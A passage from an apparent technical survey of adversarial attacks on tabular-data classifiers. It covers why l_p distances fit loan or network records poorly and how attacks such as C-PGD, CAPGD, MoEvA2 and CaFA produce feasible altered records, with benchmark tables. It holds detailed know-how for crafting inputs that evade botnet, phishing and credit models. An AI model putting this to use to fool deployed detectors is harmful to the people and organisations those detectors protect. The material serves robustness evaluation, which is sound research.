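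An evaluator comparing a new model with an established one may not need the largest ensemble, because extra passes can lower the new model's measured curve but never raise it. If that curve after 4,000 passes is already below the established model's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting the new model. Stopping there saves two-thirds of the passes, but it assumes that the established model's curve is accurate, and a stronger attack could lower that curve too.

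## What an l_p distance assumes about the inputs

Almost all the measurements so far come from images, where every feature is a brightness on the same scale. The attacks run just as well on a loan application encoded as a list of numbers, but an l_p distance may then mean very little. It measures how small a change is only if four assumptions hold.

| Assumption | Pixels | Loan record |
|---|---|---|
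| Features vary continuously | Nearly, with 256 levels | No, for employment status or number of dependants |
| Units are comparable | Yes | No, since income is in euros and age in years |
| Every feature costs the same to change | Yes, for someone who can edit the file | No, since an applicant can request a smaller loan but can't change a date of birth |
| A small distance preserves the true label | Usually, at small budgets | Not reliably |

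The first assumption, that features can take values between whole numbers, comes from the gradient step. A norm can measure the distance between two whole numbers, but a step along the gradient can land anywhere between them. The norm assumes that features have comparable units and are equally hard to change, because it treats a change of 0.1 as the same size in every feature. The gradient step also makes both of these assumptions, because the norm determines which direction is steepest.

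The last assumption, that a small change leaves the correct output the same, depends on what the inputs represent, so we can't verify it from the norm or the gradient alone. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one field differs, but a lender would be right to change its decision.

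A fixed-budget attack needs an epsilon that suits every input. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 200,000 euros and the evaluator rescales them to between 0 and 1. A budget of 0.05 then allows a change of 10,000 euros, which is 5% of the highest income but half the income of someone who earns 20,000. A minimum-norm attack needs no epsilon because it returns a separate distance for each input. But that distance still depends on the scale of each feature, and someone still has to decide whether it is small.

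### The same classifier in different units

In the two-feature example, the margin is 3x1 + 4x2 − 3 and the input is (0.6, 0.5). If we measure feature 1 in units ten times smaller, its value becomes 6 and its weight becomes 0.3. The classifier still gives every input the same margin, but the smallest l_2 change is different.

| Unit of feature 1 | Its weight | l_2 distance | Change, in the original units |
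|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.160 | (−0.096, −0.128) |
| Ten times smaller | 0.3 | 0.199 | (−0.0015, −0.199) |
| Ten times larger | 30 | 0.026 | (−0.262, −0.0035) |

With the smaller unit, nearly all the change shifts to feature 2. Relative to feature 2, feature 1 moves a hundredth as far as before, because its gradient is a tenth as large and each step of a given size in the new unit covers a tenth of the distance.

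Units can also determine whether a fixed-budget attack succeeds. An attack with an l_inf budget of 0.15 succeeds in the original units, where it can lower the margin to −0.25, but fails with the smaller unit, where the lowest margin it can reach is 0.155. Only l_0 doesn't depend on units, because it ignores how far each feature moves.

Evaluators often handle units by rescaling each numerical feature so that its lowest value in the data is 0 and its highest is 1. The scale then depends on extreme values. If one new applicant earns ten times the previous maximum, everyone else's scaled income falls to a tenth of its former value, and the same change in euros uses a tenth as much of the budget as before.

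### Categories, whole numbers and fixed features

Classifiers need numerical inputs, so developers usually convert categories with one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own feature, set to 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. With three employment statuses, someone in the second has the code (0, 1, 0). Switching to the first gives (1, 0, 0), a change of size 2 under l_1, 1.41 under l_2 and 1 under l_inf. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) points out that the size of this change is large and fixed, while a numerical feature can move by as little as the attack needs. A small budget therefore rules out category changes, and a budget large enough to allow them also allows large changes to the numerical features.

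Gradient steps don't switch cleanly from one category to another. With a budget of 0.3, the fast gradient sign method might turn (0, 1, 0) into (0.3, 0.7, 0.3), which describes no possible applicant. If the evaluator repairs the code by choosing the largest entry, the applicant gets the original status back. Under l_inf, this repair can't produce a new category until the budget reaches 0.5, where two entries can tie. Under l_2, a tie requires a change of length 0.71.

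Rounding can therefore undo a successful attack. Suppose an applicant has two existing loans, and the classifier switches from rejection to approval when the number of loans falls below 1.6. A minimum-norm attack returns a value just under 1.6, which rounds back to 2, so the classifier rejects the applicant again. The nearest whole number that gives an approval is 1, which makes the smallest valid change 1 instead of about 0.4. If the threshold were 1.4, rounding would preserve the approval but increase the change from about 0.6 to 1, which might exceed the budget.

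For images, rounding moves a pixel by at most half a brightness level, and the attacks by Carlini and Wagner and by Rony and colleagues account for this. In tabular data, one whole step can be a large part of a feature's range. Checking the label after rounding prevents false reports of success, but it doesn't help the attacker find a valid change that works.

Immutable features, such as a date of birth, are easier to handle because the attacker can use the box constraint to hold them at their current values. Fixing feature 1 in the two-feature example raises the l_2 distance from 0.16 to 0.20, because only feature 2 can change.

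### Tests on five tables

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, measured how five attacks change real tabular data. Two of their datasets, Diabetes and Breast Cancer, contain only numbers. Three also contain categories: Adult (census records), German (credit applications) and COMPAS (criminal records, used to predict reoffending). On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression model, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network. FGSM and PGD had an l_inf budget of 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 common for images. LowProFool, a minimum-norm attack designed for tables, works only on numerical features.

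The table gives the success rate and the average l_2 change for the neural network.

| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool | LowProFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.7%, 0.57 | 85.2%, 0.57 | 45.2%, 0.19 | 84.5%, 0.96 | – |
| German | 76.6%, 0.59 | 78.7%, 0.58 | 62.0%, 0.44 | 80.7%, 1.13 | – |
| COMPAS | 80.8%, 0.52 | 80.9%, 0.51 | 72.1%, 0.25 | 80.5%, 0.46 | – |
| Diabetes | 72.7%, 0.79 | 72.7%, 0.80 | 71.9%, 0.21 | 72.7%, 0.29 | 72.7%, 0.60 |
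| Breast Cancer | 96.9%, 1.42 | 96.9%, 1.47 | 82.8%, 0.28 | 96.9%, 1.54 | 96.9%, 1.71 |

The success rates of every attack except Carlini and Wagner's are within three percentage points of the network's ordinary accuracy. An attack that flips nearly every prediction in a two-class problem produces this result, because it also corrects the model's mistakes. The percentages therefore probably understate how effective these attacks were.

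He et al. conclude that attacks on tabular data involve a trade-off between effectiveness and imperceptibility. Carlini and Wagner's attack made the smallest changes but succeeded least often. For all three minimum-norm attacks, successful examples tended to be changed more than unsuccessful ones.

The way the study ran and scored the attacks may explain part of this trade-off. The average changes seem to include failed attacks. Against the support vector machine on Adult, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed inputs by an average of only 0.0006 and was counted as successful on 14.8% of them, almost exactly the model's ordinary error rate. He and colleagues excluded this model when they compared the attack's changes, but failures on the other models could also have lowered its averages. The study also limited the attack to 10 iterations and 10 search steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner allowed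 10,000 optimiser steps for each weight.

DeepFool's figures are also odd, because it looks for the smallest l_2 change, yet its changes were longer than FGSM's on three of the five datasets. On Adult, its average was 0.64 for logistic regression and 0.11 for the support vector machine, although both models have a flat decision boundary. The software probably gave DeepFool probabilities instead of logits, since the neural network's last layer was a softmax. Probabilities are almost flat where a model is confident, so linearising them puts the boundary much too far away. With two classes and a logit margin of 5, the first step would be sized to lower the margin by 74.

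The study also measured how noticeable the changes were in other ways:

- Sparsity counts the changed features. Every attack changed nearly all the numerical features, for example at least 7.4 of the 8 in Diabetes on average, except in the excluded case.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to changes that run against the usual spread and correlations of the data. For logistic regression on Diabetes, it was 0.138 for FGSM, 0.050 for DeepFool and 0.033 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.
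- Sensitivity divides each numerical change by that feature's standard deviation and adds up the results, so it penalises changes to features that hardly vary. The figures for the same three attacks were 1.69, 0.48 and 0.29.

Some of the altered records were absurd or described a different person. DeepFool's attack on the neural network for Adult changed race in 9.95% of records, sex in 5.3% and marital status in 16.8%. The other attacks changed none of these, but only because they couldn't switch a one-hot category. In one Diabetes record, DeepFool raised a body mass index of 29.7 to 59.9, and LowProFool raised it to 67.1.

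### The 2025 benchmark

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to 11 datasets and four models, including two transformers built for tabular data. It rescaled every numerical feature to between 0 and 1, added the basic iterative method and left out LowProFool.

The benchmark shows that it is hard to choose one epsilon for tables. For each dataset and model, He and colleagues looked for the budget at which an attack's success rate stopped rising. For FGSM, this budget ranged from 0.07 on Higgs, a set of particle-physics measurements, to 1 for some models on Adult and on phoneme, a set of speech measurements. A budget of 1 lets every feature take any value in its range, so it no longer restricts the attack.

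They also counted how many altered records were outliers, meaning that the Mahalanobis distance exceeded a statistical threshold. The ranges cover the four models.

| Dataset | FGSM, PGD and basic iterative method | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 100% | 20% to 46% | 14% to 34% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 22% to 51% | 6% to 9% |
| Electricity | 60% to 88% | 12% to 39% | 2% to 9% |

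The gap partly reflects the budgets. *TabAttackBench* gives 0.3 as the common budget for the three fixed-budget attacks, but some reported distances are too large for that. PGD's average l_2 change for the ordinary neural network on Adult was 4.42, while changing each of the 105 features by the full 0.3 gives an l_2 change of only 3.07. The attacks therefore seem to have used the separate budget for each dataset and model, which was 1 here. Searching for the smallest successful budget on each input, as AttackBench does, would make the comparison fairer.

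Minimum-norm attacks don't always stay close to the data either. On the Breast Cancer dataset, between 67% and 93% of the records altered by DeepFool and by Carlini and Wagner's attack were outliers.

DeepFool had the best overall balance between success and imperceptibility. This time it worked on logits, and its average l_2 change on Adult was between 0.30 and 0.41, compared with 0.96 for the neural network in 2024. The models differ, but the smaller change fits the explanation that using probabilities caused the earlier overshooting.

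PGD also altered about half of the categorical features on every model, while the other attacks left them almost untouched on neural networks. He and colleagues suggest that PGD's projection made this possible. The random start is a likelier cause, because the basic iterative method has the same l_inf limits but no random start. A random start moves each zero in a one-hot code up or down, and clipping then resets the lowered ones to zero. The random start alone would therefore change about half the entries, mostly by fractions rather than by switching the category.

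### The objection from images

The fourth assumption is questionable even for pixels. Sharif and colleagues argued in 2018 that l_p closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, and *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) reaches the same conclusion.

Two images can look alike without a small l_p distance between them, because people ignore some changes that are large under every l_p norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the examples of slightly rotating or shifting a picture. In an extreme case, a 28 by 28 image whose pixel columns alternate between black and white looks almost the same after a sideways shift of one pixel, but every pixel has changed by 1, the largest change possible when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

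Two images can be close in l_p distance and still look different to people, because a small change in the right place can remove an important edge. A change that erases that edge can have the same l_2 norm as faint noise spread over the background.

Researchers often adopted these norms without testing them. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used them. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. Based on its own study of human perception, the paper cautions against p-norms and three alternatives, including distances computed from a neural network's internal representation.

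*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the l_p ball with a limit on LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares a network's internal activations on two images, using weights fitted to human judgements. LPIPS can capture similarities that a pixel norm misses, but it depends on a network that may itself be vulnerable to attack. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that perturbations too small for people to notice often changed which of two images a metric scored as closer to a third.

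One defense of l_p balls is that they provide a precise minimum test. The set of allowed changes is exactly defined, projection onto it is simple, and anyone can check whether a reported example lies inside it. A network that misclassifies a photograph after an invisible change of 8/255 has failed, regardless of what other changes it should withstand.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that closeness isn't necessary, because a minimum test doesn't have to cover rotations. It answers the other half of the objection only when the budget is too small for any allowed change to alter the true label. It also means that passing the test shows resistance only to the allowed changes. The reply is weaker for tabular data, because even a small ball can contain records that couldn't exist or that should have a different label.

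### Weighted norms and other repairs

A weighted norm multiplies each feature's change by a chosen weight before measuring it, so that changes to some features count for more. With weights v1 and v2, the l_2 size of a change becomes

√((v1·r1)² + (v2·r2)²).

Setting v1 to 10 and v2 to 1 in the two-feature example has the same effect as measuring feature 1 in units ten times smaller. A weighted norm therefore still depends on scale, but the evaluator can choose the scale for a reason. A high weight can represent a change that is hard to make or easy to notice, and an infinite weight means the feature can't be changed at all.

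*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet et al., 2019) introduced LowProFool, which weights each numerical feature by the absolute value of its correlation with the label, on the theory that people checking a record look most closely at the features that matter most. The attack therefore favours features that seem unimportant but still affect the classifier. At a success rate of 95%, LowProFool's weighted changes were much smaller than DeepFool's, but Ballet and colleagues never reached 100% success with satisfactory weighted distances.

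The results of He and colleagues were less favourable. On Diabetes with logistic regression, LowProFool's average l_2 change was 0.75, compared with 0.27 for DeepFool. They measured unweighted distance, which LowProFool isn't designed to minimise, so this comparison can't show whether it works as intended. But the body mass index of 67.1 shows that weighting doesn't keep features within plausible values. Correlation with the label is also a poor guide to how hard a feature is to change, since a weakly correlated feature can be impossible to change.

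Other fixes replace the norm. He et al. suggest Gower's distance, which compares numerical features relative to their range and counts categories as either the same or different. This treats numerical and categorical features more evenly, but categorical values are still discrete, so an attacker can't search over them by following a gradient.

He, Stevens and colleagues instead train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short list of continuous numbers and reconstructs a record from them. The attacker changes the compressed version, and the network's decoder turns it back into numbers and valid categories. This produced far fewer outliers than FGSM and PGD across six datasets. The method works well only if the autoencoder reconstructs records accurately. Even a small change to the compressed version may still change the true label.

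It is still unclear which distance best matches what a loan officer or fraud investigator would notice. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) uses the ordinary l_2 norm because no one had tested the alternatives it reviewed, including LowProFool, against human judgement.

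## Why dependencies among features are left out, and how they can be added

Even with a perfect measure of distance, an attack can produce a record that can't exist. For example, a loan application lists the amount, interest rate, term and monthly instalment, and the first three determine the fourth. If an attack lowers only the instalment by a few euros, the change is small, but no real application could contain those numbers. A feature dependency is an explicit rule that links the values of two or more features, such as the formula for the instalment. A feasible example is an altered input that satisfies every such rule and in which each feature has the right type and a value within its allowed range.

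### Rules and correlations

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, write the instalment rule as

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

where L is the loan, R is the monthly interest rate and T is the number of months. A loan of 10,000 euros at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14 euros. If the attacker cuts the loan to 9,500 euros, the instalment has to fall to 315.54.

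A correlation is only a tendency. People with more education usually earn more, but many don't, so a record that goes against this correlation is unusual but possible, unlike one that breaks a rule. He and colleagues use the term "feature interdependency" for both rules and correlations. Their examples include a rule, that a person's age must match their age group, and a correlation, that income should fit age and education.

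Statistical tests for outliers can miss a change that breaks a rule linking features. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, divides a change by the spread of the data in the direction of the change. If a total always equals the sum of its parts, the data have no spread in the direction that breaks this rule, so the calculation would divide by zero. A common workaround, the pseudo-inverse, gives that direction no weight, so breaking the rule adds nothing to the distance.

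### Why nothing keeps the result feasible

The argument that standard attacks ignore dependencies has four steps:

1. A standard attack may return any input that lies inside the box and, if it has a budget, inside the l_p ball.
2. The ball limits the size of the change, and the box limits each feature separately. Neither contains a rule about which values can occur together.
3. The input gradient gives the rate at which a score changes with each feature while the others stay fixed. It describes how the model combines features, not which combinations can occur.
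4. The attack uses no other information about the domain, so nothing keeps its result feasible.

The shared budget under l_1 and l_2 does link features in one sense, but it doesn't depend on what they mean.

Some perturbed inputs will be feasible by chance. If a rule only sets a limit, such as that a web address must be at least as long as its hostname, a small change often still satisfies it. But in two dimensions, an equality confines the feasible inputs to a line or curve, and a step in almost any direction moves off it.

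Gradients capture interactions between features inside the model, but not dependencies between features in the data. If a margin contains the product x1·x2, its derivative with respect to x1 includes the term x2, so the gradient for one feature depends on the value of another. But suppose each record contains two parts, a and b, and their total t. A classifier with the margin t − 0.5 and one with the margin a + b − 0.5 agree on every real record. With the features in the order (a, b, t), the first has the gradient (0, 0, 1) and the second has (1, 1, 0). An attacker who saw only one of these gradients couldn't infer from it that t = a + b.

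### Two rules in the two-feature example

The two-feature example has the margin f(x) = 3x1 + 4x2 − 3 and the input (0.6, 0.5), where f is 0.8. If no rule links the two features, the smallest l_2 change that reaches the boundary is 0.16.

Suppose the two features must add up to 1.1, as they do at the original input. The margin then equals 1.4 − x1, and since x1 can't exceed 1, the margin never falls below 0.4. No feasible example in the box therefore changes the label. DeepFool still reports a distance of 0.16, because it moves to (0.504, 0.372), where the features add up to only 0.876.

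An attacker could try to repair this point by moving it to the nearest point that satisfies the rule. This raises both features by 0.112, to (0.616, 0.484), and gives a margin of 0.784, which undoes 98% of the attack.

Now suppose the rule is x1 = 2·x2 − 0.4, which the original input also satisfies. Both features can fall, as long as x1 falls twice as far as x2. The change (−0.16, −0.08) leads to (0.44, 0.42), where the margin is zero. Its length is 0.179, only 12% longer than DeepFool's change. Repairing DeepFool's point instead gives (0.472, 0.436), where the margin is 0.16 and the label is still correct.

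### The distance under linear rules

The same calculation works for any set of linear equalities and an affine margin with weights w. The rules can be written as Cx = d, where the matrix C has one row per rule and no redundant rows. Since the original input x satisfies the rules, x + r satisfies them exactly when Cr = 0. The matrix P = I − Cᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹C projects a vector onto the directions the rules allow.

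1. An allowed change already lies in those directions, so Pr = r.
2. Because P is symmetric, w·r = w·(Pr) = (Pw)·r.
3. The product (Pw)·r can't exceed ||Pw||_2 · ||r||_2 in size. To bring the margin from f to zero, r must therefore have a length of at least |f| / ||Pw||_2.
4. The change r = −f · Pw / ||Pw||_2² has exactly this length and reaches the boundary.

For one rule c·x = d, the projection is Pw = w − (w·c / ||c||_2²)·c. The table applies the formula before the box.

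| Rule | Pw | Distance | Boundary point | In the box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 0.160 | (0.504, 0.372) | Yes |
| x1 + x2 = 1.1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1.131 | (1.4, −0.3) | No |
| x1 = 2·x2 − 0.4 | (4, 2) | 0.179 | (0.44, 0.42) | Yes |

Projection never lengthens a vector, so adding rules can't shorten the true distance. If Pw is zero, no allowed change affects the margin. In the example, this would happen if the rule were 3x1 + 4x2 = 3.8, which fixes the margin at 0.8.

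The formula also explains why repairing an attack afterwards works so badly. When the attacker projects DeepFool's point back onto the rules, the attack keeps a fraction ||Pw||_2² / ||w||_2² of its effect, which is 2% for the first rule and 80% for the second. It keeps the whole effect only when w already lies in an allowed direction.

In the earlier example with a total and its parts, both classifiers have a margin of 0.3 on the record a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and t = 0.8. Without the rule, the distance to the boundary is 0.30 for the first classifier and 0.21 for the second. With the rule, Pw is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) for both, so both distances are 0.37. The ordinary distance depends on how a model divides its weight among redundant features, even though that division doesn't change the model's output on any real record.

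### Can PGD project onto the rules?

The second objection is that PGD already moves each point to the nearest one in an allowed set, which does not have to be a ball cut by a box. This is right when the rules relating the features are convex, meaning that any point on the straight line between two feasible inputs is also feasible. Linear equalities and inequalities have this property, and standard optimisation software can find the nearest point that satisfies them together with the ball and the box.

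Even then, the attacker may have to change the step. With the rule x1 + x2 = 1.1, a sign step of 0.05 moves the input to (0.55, 0.45), and projection returns it to the nearest point on the line, (0.6, 0.5), where it started. An l_2 step of the same length moves the input by (−0.03, −0.04), and projection turns this into (0.005, −0.005), which is in the right direction but only about a seventh as long. Projecting the gradient before the step, rather than the point after it, avoids this loss of length. DeepFool can use the same correction by replacing ∇f with the projected gradient P∇f.

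Many real rules aren't convex. The rule x1·x2 = 0.3 allows (0.6, 0.5) and (0.3, 1), but not the point halfway between them, where the product is 0.3375. The instalment formula, whole numbers and "if-then" rules have the same problem. PGD may then have to search many separate cases at every step to find the nearest allowed point. So PGD can be adapted to certain rules, but the standard version doesn't include them.

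### What the standard attacks do to real records

He and colleagues looked for broken dependencies in COMPAS, where each record gives both a person's age and an age category. In one record, DeepFool changed the age from 80 to 18 but left the category at "Greater than 45". In another, it changed the age from 83 to 18 and the category to "Less than 25". They consider the match in the second record a coincidence, because DeepFool has no mechanism for keeping the two features consistent.

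Both altered records also describe an 18-year-old with 38 previous offences. That breaks no explicit rule, but few people would believe it.

Both examples were selected from attacks on one logistic regression model, and He and colleagues don't report how often any attack broke the rule. Their broader conclusion, that none of the five attacks they tested handles dependencies systematically, follows from the algorithms. It also holds for FGSM and PGD, which may break this rule more often because, if ages 18 to 90 are scaled to between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.3 can change an age from 50 to 28 but can't switch a one-hot category.

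Simonetto and colleagues measured feasibility directly, using two neural networks. One predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans, and the other detects botnets (groups of hijacked computers) from network traffic. The loan data have 47 features and 10 rules that link them, 7 of which are non-linear. The botnet data have 756 features and 360 such rules, one of which follows from the maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes.

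They developed the C-PGD and MoEvA2 attacks, and also tried repairing PGD's output with Gurobi, a mathematical solver that searches for a nearby point that satisfies all the rules and stays within the budget.

| Data | Attack | Rules satisfied | Label changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD with solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
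| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Botnet | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet | PGD with solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet | C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| Botnet | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PGD alone is a misleading test of the botnet detector's robustness, whether or not the evaluator checks the rules. The detector appears to have no robustness if the rules are ignored, but checking them leaves PGD with no successful attack. The evaluator might then conclude that the detector is safe, which MoEvA2's results show is wrong.

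The solver failed on the botnet data in the same way as the repair in the two-feature example. It made every record feasible, but the classifier then gave each one its original label again. On the loan data, the solver usually found no feasible record within the budget.

### Rule violations as part of the loss

C-PGD, short for constrained PGD, adds the rules to the loss that PGD maximises. For each rule, a penalty measures how far the current point is from satisfying it:

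| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| a = b | the absolute value of a − b |
| a must be on a given list | the distance to the nearest value on the list |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | the sum of their penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | the smaller of their penalties |

The user writes the rules in ordinary arithmetic, and the software converts them into penalties. A rule may refer to the original input, for example to prevent an attacker from reducing the number of connections. C-PGD then takes steps to increase the usual loss minus the sum of the penalties. It uses gradients only for the convex penalties and applies a separate repair for the other rules after each step.

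In the two-feature example, suppose the rule is x1 = 2·x2 − 0.4 and each sign step is 0.05. The penalty is at its minimum of zero at the original input, so it adds no gradient and the first step lowers both features as usual.

| Step | Input | Size of the violation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.50) | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
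| 4 | (0.40, 0.40) | 0 | −0.20 |

At step 2 the penalty pushes the second feature back up, and by step 4 the attack has found a feasible example that the model misclassifies.

The same attack fails when the rule is x1 + x2 = 1.1. The loss pulls both features down more strongly than the penalty pushes them up, so within a budget of 0.2 the attack ends at (0.4, 0.3), the same point ordinary PGD reaches. The model mislabels this input, but the features add up to 0.7 instead of 1.1. Multiplying the penalty by 10 makes the attack alternate between the original input and (0.55, 0.45). A penalty therefore discourages violations without ruling them out, and its weight matters much as it does in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

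The two goals also conflict in the loan results. C-PGD satisfied the rules on 61.68% of records and changed the label on 22.03%. If these outcomes were unrelated, about 13.6% of records would show both, but only 9.85% did. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the failure on the botnet data to the number of rules. Each of the 360 rules adds its own gradient, and these gradients often point in different or opposite directions. Doubling the iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the success rate only to 10.75% on the loan data and left it at zero on the botnet data.

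### CAPGD and the repair of calculated features

Some of C-PGD's weakness came from its search method. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) introduces CAPGD, which keeps the penalties but uses Auto-PGD's momentum and its rule for halving the step size. It also runs from two starting points, the original record and a random point in the ball.

CAPGD also adds a repair after every step, which recalculates any feature that a rule defines in terms of others, as the instalment formula does. With the rule x1 = 2·x2 − 0.4, the first step reaches (0.55, 0.45), and the repair changes this to (0.50, 0.45). The second step lowers x2 to 0.40, and the repair sets x1 to 0.40 as well. The label is now wrong after two steps instead of four.

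The choice of which feature to recalculate can determine whether the margin falls or rises. With x1 + x2 = 1.1, suppose the attack lowers x2 by 0.05 and recalculates x1. The input becomes (0.65, 0.45) and the margin falls to 0.75. If the attack instead lowers x1 by 0.05 and recalculates x2, the input becomes (0.55, 0.55) and the margin rises to 0.85. The ordinary gradient for x1 leaves out the effect of x2 rising to satisfy the rule. Substituting the rule into the model before computing the gradient would correct this.

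*Constrained Adaptive Attack* tested five neural network architectures for tabular data on four datasets, with an l_2 budget of 0.5. Its attack, CAA, combines CAPGD with MoEvA2. The table gives robust accuracy for some of the 20 combinations of architecture and dataset, with infeasible results counted as failed attacks. The URL dataset contains phishing addresses, and WiDS contains data on intensive-care patients.

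| Data and network | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

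CAPGD is the best evidence that gradient attacks can handle dependencies, at least when there are few of them. It succeeded on every record that C-PGD could attack and on thousands more. It never succeeded on the botnet data, even with extra iterations. That data has the same 360 rules under which C-PGD failed in 2021.

### Evolutionary search

MoEvA2 evolves a population of altered records instead of using gradients. It tries to minimize three separate objectives: the score for the original class, the distance from the original record and the total penalty for broken rules.

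1. Fill the population with copies of the original record.
2. Combine pairs of records, taking some features from one and some from the other.
3. Alter some features at random, leaving immutable ones alone and keeping the rest in range.
4. Evaluate every record on the three objectives and keep the best ones for the next generation.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of generations.

"Best" here means that no other record is at least as good on all three objectives and better on one. Suppose record A has a score of 0.6, a distance of 0.1 and no penalty, and record B has a score of 0.4, a distance of 0.2 and no penalty. Both survive, because A has the smaller distance and B has the lower score. A third record with a score of 0.4, a distance of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.1 drops out first, because it matches B's score but is worse on distance and penalty. The attacker doesn't have to choose a weight for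 the penalty, and the search can pass through infeasible records on the way to a feasible one.

Starting from copies of the original record helps because that record satisfies every rule. Simonetto and colleagues found this more effective than starting from random records.

The search has to run the model many times. On the botnet data, its success rate was 12.92% after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. The l_2 budget of 4 was also generous, since it lets an attacker move 16 features across their whole range, but results were similar for budgets from 0.5 to 8.

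MoEvA2 needs only the model's output probabilities and the rules, so it can also attack random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient. It succeeded on 41.51% of loan records, 39.30% of malware files, 31.89% of phishing addresses and 5.41% of botnet records.

CAA runs CAPGD first and uses MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD failed. The two attacks complement each other. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records that the other attacks in the comparison missed, and MoEvA2 on 953. CAA had the lowest or joint lowest robust accuracy in 19 of the 20 combinations. In the remaining combination, the graph-search attack BF* was ahead by 0.6 percentage points. On the loan data with the RLN network, CAA took 10 seconds and MoEvA2 alone took 50. On the botnet data, CAA was slightly slower than MoEvA2 alone because the time spent on CAPGD was wasted.

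The 95.3% for TabTransformer on the botnet data might overstate its robustness. Two other networks, RLN and VIME, had robust accuracies of 94.0% and 40.8% under CAA's standard search of 100 generations, but both accuracies fell to zero with 1,000 generations. TabTransformer and a fifth network, STG, remained robust under the longer search, but without a proof of robustness, an even longer or different search could still succeed.

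### Changing linked features together

FENCE, which Chernikova and Oprea published in 2019, accounts for the dependencies at each step. As Simonetto and colleagues describe it, the attacker divides the features into families whose members depend on one another. At each iteration, the attack picks the feature with the largest gradient, changes it together with its family, and adjusts any values that break a rule until they are feasible.

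Suppose an attack on a botnet detector raises the number of bytes in a connection from 10,000 to 20,000. If the connection has 8 packets of at most 1,500 bytes each, it can carry only 12,000 bytes, so the attack must also raise the number of packets to at least 14.

This approach handles rules that are awkward to express as a smooth penalty, and the attack never has to correct a long series of infeasible steps. However, it must be adapted to each domain, which takes work. Simonetto et al. say that the published code is too closely tied to botnet detection to reuse elsewhere. He et al. left FENCE out of their comparison because their datasets came without the domain rules it needs.

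Some attacks use correlations for the same purpose. Simonetto and colleagues cite a version of FGSM by Tian and colleagues that multiplies the sign of the gradient by a correlation matrix, so that related features change together. This can make the changes look more natural, but it doesn't guarantee that a total still equals the sum of its parts.

### Rules mined from the data

All these methods need someone to write down the rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts them from the training data with a tool from database research. The tool finds denial constraints, each of which lists comparisons between two records that can't all be true. For example, two bank clients can't have the same number of earlier marketing contacts but different outcomes from the last campaign. If the second client had no earlier contacts, and so no known outcome, this becomes a rule for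 a single record that a client with no earlier contacts can't have a known outcome.

A mined constraint qualifies if no more than 1% of the training data violate it, so one faulty record can't eliminate a useful rule. CaFA then ranks the constraints and usually keeps 5,000.

The attack has two parts. The first, TabPGD, adapts PGD to tables by scaling each step to the feature's range, rounding integer features to whole numbers and switching categorical features directly from one category to another. It limits changes to a thirtieth of each numerical feature's range and stops as soon as the label changes. An optional extra stage, CWL0, reduces the number of changed features as Carlini and Wagner's l_0 attack does.

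In the second part, a solver called Z3 moves the result to a point that satisfies the mined constraints. CaFA has the solver change as few features as possible, and at most half of them, because each extra change could undo the attack.

The table gives the share of records with a wrong label that also satisfied the mined constraints. The target was an ordinary neural network trained to detect phishing sites, predict which bank clients would buy a service, or predict income on the Adult data.

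| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with solver | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
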